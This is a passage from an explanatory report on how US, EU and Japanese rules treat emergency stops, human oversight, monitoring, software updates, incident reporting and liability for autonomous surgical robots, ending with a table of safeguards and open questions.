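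There is a good case for flexible rules on fallbacks, because requiring every robot to freeze at once would be dangerous while a clip is half closed. The case for flexibility in measurement is weaker. Hospitals cannot compare two robots if each manufacturer chooses its own way to time a stop or count false alarms. Limits on cybersecurity requirements also deserve caution, since someone who can alter a robot's commands may also be able to disable a software stop. Manufacturers already do some security testing. MedDeviceGuide's *Robotic Surgery Devices* notes that Intuitive's March 2026 submission for da Vinci instruments listed penetration testing, in which testers try to break into a system.

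The FDA held a public workshop on the excluded robots on 2 and 3 December 2026. *Evaluating Benefit-Risk in Robotic Medical Devices with Autonomous or Remote Teleoperation Capabilities* (2026) invited manufacturers, clinicians, patients and the public to share their experience. The programme covered terminology, technical issues, benefits and risks, and possible future policy, including for robots not yet on sale. RAPS reports that the meeting focused on the safety and promise of these robots. A workshop does not create requirements, but *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that surgical robots are among the agency's guidance priorities for the 2027 fiscal year.

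Device rules can solve only part of the problem in remote surgery. In March 2026, the Society of Robotic Surgery (2026) planned a panel on how to handle delays, lost connections and "fail-safe transition", and on which questions belong to device regulation rather than licensing, liability or hospital credentials. Japan's telesurgery guidelines offer one answer by requiring a surgeon at the bedside who can finish the operation. American device guidance could recommend a button that transfers control, but it could not ensure that a small hospital employs someone able to use it.

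### Grading AI by independence and harm

The FDA is also considering how to regulate devices built on generative AI, meaning models that produce text, images or other output. It issued a discussion paper on 18 August 2026, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Katten, in an article with the same title, stresses that the paper is a basis for dialogue, not draft guidance or policy.

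The FDA's discussion paper on generative AI medical devices proposes grading a device both on how independently it acts and on how much harm a wrong output could do. It also covers "agentic" systems, which carry out tasks rather than only answering questions. According to AuntMinnie's *FDA issues discussion paper on GenAI medical devices*, a manufacturer would first test the device's competence against benchmarks outside the clinic and then confirm the result in clinical use. After approval, riskier devices would be monitored more intensively.

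The paper's two scales would work well for surgery, although the paper is not about surgical robots and a robot that mills bone from a fixed plan uses no generative AI. The scales separate how independently a robot acts from how much harm it can do, which a single level of autonomy combines. For example, a camera holder that follows the instruments acts more independently than a robot that asks permission before it clips an artery, but it can do far less harm. This fits the IEC's view that autonomy and risk are different things.

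A third scale, for how much time people have to correct an error, would help with moving robots. Two robots that cut near a tumour without asking for approval are equally independent and could do the same harm, but a supervisor has a much better chance of stopping the slower one.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the two-scale approach in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), but warns that badly calibrated rules could delay useful devices and drive investment abroad. It also asks the FDA to consider how clinicians oversee these tools in practice. The Chamber represents device manufacturers and AI developers, who would bear the cost of stricter rules, so its support suggests that the basic structure is not very controversial. The harder dispute will probably be over how much evidence each grade requires.

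### European law on stops and human oversight

In the European Union, a surgical robot has to meet the Medical Device Regulation of 2017. A notified body, an independent organisation that certifies products, checks the manufacturer's evidence before the robot goes on sale. The manufacturer has to reduce risk first through the design itself, then through protective measures such as alarms, and only then through warnings and training. For example, if a robot could move more slowly near arteries, the manufacturer should design it to do so before relying on a warning in the manual for surgeons to watch more closely.

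The regulation also requires measures to remove or reduce the risks from a single fault. If the patient's safety depends on an external power supply, the device needs an alarm for power failure. Treatment devices with a diagnostic function that largely determines the patient's care, including closed-loop systems, go into the highest risk class. This arguably covers a robot that images tissue, decides where to cut and then cuts, depending on the robot.

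A more specific rule on emergency stops comes from a law on machines. Where a medical device is also a machine, the Medical Device Regulation applies the Machinery Directive's safety requirements if they are more specific than its own. Under the directive, a machine needs an emergency stop unless the stop would not reduce the risk. The stop has to:

- end the dangerous process as quickly as possible without creating additional risks;
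- trigger protective movements, or allow them, where necessary;
- hold until someone deliberately releases it, without restarting the machine on release.

These conditions suit surgery well. If a robot finishes closing a clip after someone presses the button, that could arguably count as a protective movement. The directive gives no time limit and does not define which movements qualify, so the manufacturer and the notified body have to decide both. A new Machinery Regulation replaces the directive on 20 January 2027.

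The EU's AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems. These include AI that is itself a medical device, or a safety component of one, if a notified body must assess the device. A learned controller such as SRT-H's would count as AI under the Act, but a bone-milling robot that follows fixed rules may not.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk system while it is in use. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, detect abnormal behaviour, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse its output. They must also be able to interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state". The oversight measures must match the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting in which it is used.

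The EU AI Act does not define a safe state, so it does not limit how long a robot can remain in one. A robot that froze with a kidney's artery clamped might therefore satisfy a narrow reading of Article 14 even while the lack of blood flow damaged the kidney.

A stop button alone would not meet Article 14's other conditions. In the experiment with still images, surgeons accepted three out of five wrong suggestions. If they did the same with a manufacturer's robot, the manufacturer would struggle to claim that they can oversee its suggestions effectively. The sensible way to demonstrate oversight is to introduce errors deliberately and test whether surgeons notice and correct them, although Article 14 does not set a pass mark.

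University of Verona's *Workshop at ICRA 2024* (2024), an announcement for a robotics research meeting, interprets the Act as requiring continuous human supervision and the ability to stop or modify the system's actions. It concludes that designers should add autonomous tasks to teleoperated robots that can switch seamlessly between autonomy and teleoperation. That would be a good design for keyhole surgery, but Article 14 does not require it. A bone-cutting robot could also comply by stopping safely and letting the surgeon take over with a saw.

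These duties are not yet in force for medical devices. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed the Act's high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as the National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The later date applies to AI in products that other EU laws already regulate, including medical devices. In December 2025, the European Commission also proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act where most high-risk duties would not apply directly. Under that proposal, any requirement for human oversight would have to come from the device rules.

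### Which failures have to be reported?

In the United States, a manufacturer must tell the FDA within 30 days of learning that its device may have caused a death or serious injury, or that it malfunctioned in a way that would probably cause one if it happened again. The limit is five working days if the manufacturer has to act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to the public. Hospitals have ten working days to report deaths and serious injuries, but they do not have to report malfunctions that harmed nobody. This is one reason the FDA's database cannot show how often robots fail.

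EU manufacturers normally have 15 days to report a serious incident, but only 10 days after a death or an unexpected serious deterioration in a patient's health, and 2 days for a serious threat to public health. They must also report a significant rise in less serious incidents, which could reveal that a monitor is getting worse before it injures anyone.

Neither system works well for errors that a surgeon catches. The FDA defines a malfunction as a failure to meet the device's specifications or otherwise perform as intended. Suppose a robot proposes a cut through the bile duct and the surgeon rejects it. If the specifications state that the surgeon reviews every plan because some will be wrong, the manufacturer could argue that the robot worked as intended. A reviewer could reply that nobody intends a robot to propose cutting the bile duct. Either way, the FDA is unlikely to learn of the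 event unless someone at the hospital tells the manufacturer.

The robot could automatically log every rejected plan, protective stop and takeover, along with the number of operations. Manufacturers could use this log to calculate how often these events occur, which they cannot do from voluntary reports. The FDA's discussion paper proposes monitoring that could use such data.

### Changing the software after approval

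A manufacturer needs a new 510(k) if a change could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of a cleared device. For a learned controller, that could mean a new submission after each important round of training. American law therefore allows a predetermined change control plan, in which the FDA agrees to certain changes in advance. In its guidance for AI software, the FDA asks manufacturers to describe the changes, provide a protocol for making and testing them, and assess their effects.

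For example, a plan for retraining a failure monitor might require every new version to catch at least 95% of failures in a fixed test, with false alarms in no more than 3% of successful runs. Huang and colleagues' main version would pass, with 95.6% and 2.5%. Their four retrained versions averaged 93.4% and 4.7%. A version with those results would fail both requirements, and the hospital would keep the old software. The test should also include new cases, because repeated training can produce software that does well on the old cases but badly on patients.

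Changes made outside the company are the hardest to control. A robot's software may rely on a large general-purpose model that another developer can alter without asking the robot's manufacturer. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports that the FDA is considering a voluntary scheme in which model developers would give the agency confidential information about their models. The manufacturer would still have to show that its device was safe. For a surgical robot, the simplest precaution is to run a fixed copy of the model and change it only after testing.

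Japan and the EU have similar arrangements. Since 2020, Japan has allowed manufacturers to get plans for future improvements approved in advance. Under the EU's AI Act, changes that the manufacturer defined at the first assessment do not require a new assessment. MedTech Dive reports that the FDA has also planned, if resources allow, to finalise broader guidance on managing AI software throughout its life.

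### Who is liable when a takeover fails?

Suppose a robot detects bleeding, stops, and gives the surgeon 3 seconds to take over, but the surgeon needs 8 and the patient is injured. The surgeon may be liable for inattention, the hospital for poor training or staffing, and the manufacturer for a design that gave too little time. More than one of them can be liable.

A warning that the surgeon must "supervise at all times" would not necessarily protect the manufacturer. In the bolting experiment, an experienced operator needed 3 to 10 seconds to gain control after the robot had stopped. A manufacturer that knew of such results and still allowed only 3 seconds would struggle to argue that the surgeon's delay was unforeseeable. But a surgeon who had left the room, or had never practised the takeover, would have a much weaker defence.

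In *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical* (2017), a case about a da Vinci prostate removal, the Washington State Supreme Court held that the manufacturer had a duty to warn the hospital that bought the robot, not only the surgeon. The hospital needed the information to decide who was qualified to use it. For an autonomous robot, that reasoning would probably extend to warnings about how long it takes a person to take over and which errors a supervisor is likely to miss.

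The route to market also affects which claims an injured patient can bring against the manufacturer. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that federal law blocks most state-law claims about the safety of a device with premarket approval. The Court had allowed such claims against a device with 510(k) clearance in *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996). If autonomy moves surgical robots from the 510(k) route to premarket approval, the FDA will examine them more thoroughly, but injured patients may find it harder to sue the manufacturer. They could still sue the surgeon or the hospital, even for an error that came mainly from the robot.

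In the EU, a new Product Liability Directive covers products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, and a manufacturer can be liable for defects caused by its later updates or by its failure to supply a necessary safety update. Courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the product breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. A missing or badly designed emergency stop could therefore add to the manufacturer's costs in court as well as at certification.

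In any of these cases, who pays could depend on the robot's log. The log should show when the robot detected the problem, when it alerted the surgeon, what was on the screen, and when control passed between them. Since the manufacturer usually designs the log, hospitals should get a readable copy soon after an operation. Otherwise the surgeon would be held responsible for events that only the manufacturer could reconstruct.

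### Safeguards, rules and gaps

| Safeguard | Binding rules | Standards and guidance | Main question left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop | EU machinery requirements | IEC 60601-1 and IEC 80601-2-77 | What the arm and cutting current should do in each phase |
| Response to a fault | EU Medical Device Regulation; US quality regulation | IEC's single-fault and essential-performance requirements | How to treat a wrong decision when no part has failed |
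| Runtime monitor | General duties to control risk | FDA discussion paper, for generative AI only | How many errors it must catch, and with how many false alarms |
| Human supervision | Article 14 of the EU AI Act, for medical devices from August 2028 | IEC TR 60601-4-1; FDA human factors guidance | How often surgeons must catch errors in tests |
| Takeover | Article 14, which requires the ability to intervene | FDA draft guidance, which excludes autonomous robots | How much time the surgeon must have |
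| Conversion | Duties of care on surgeons and hospitals | Japan's guidelines, for remote surgery | Who must be in the room when a robot works by itself |
| Software updates | US clearance rules and agreed change plans; EU certification | FDA guidance on change plans | How to control changes to another company's model |
| Incident reports | US and EU reporting deadlines | FDA discussion paper on monitoring | Whether to count errors that the surgeon catches |
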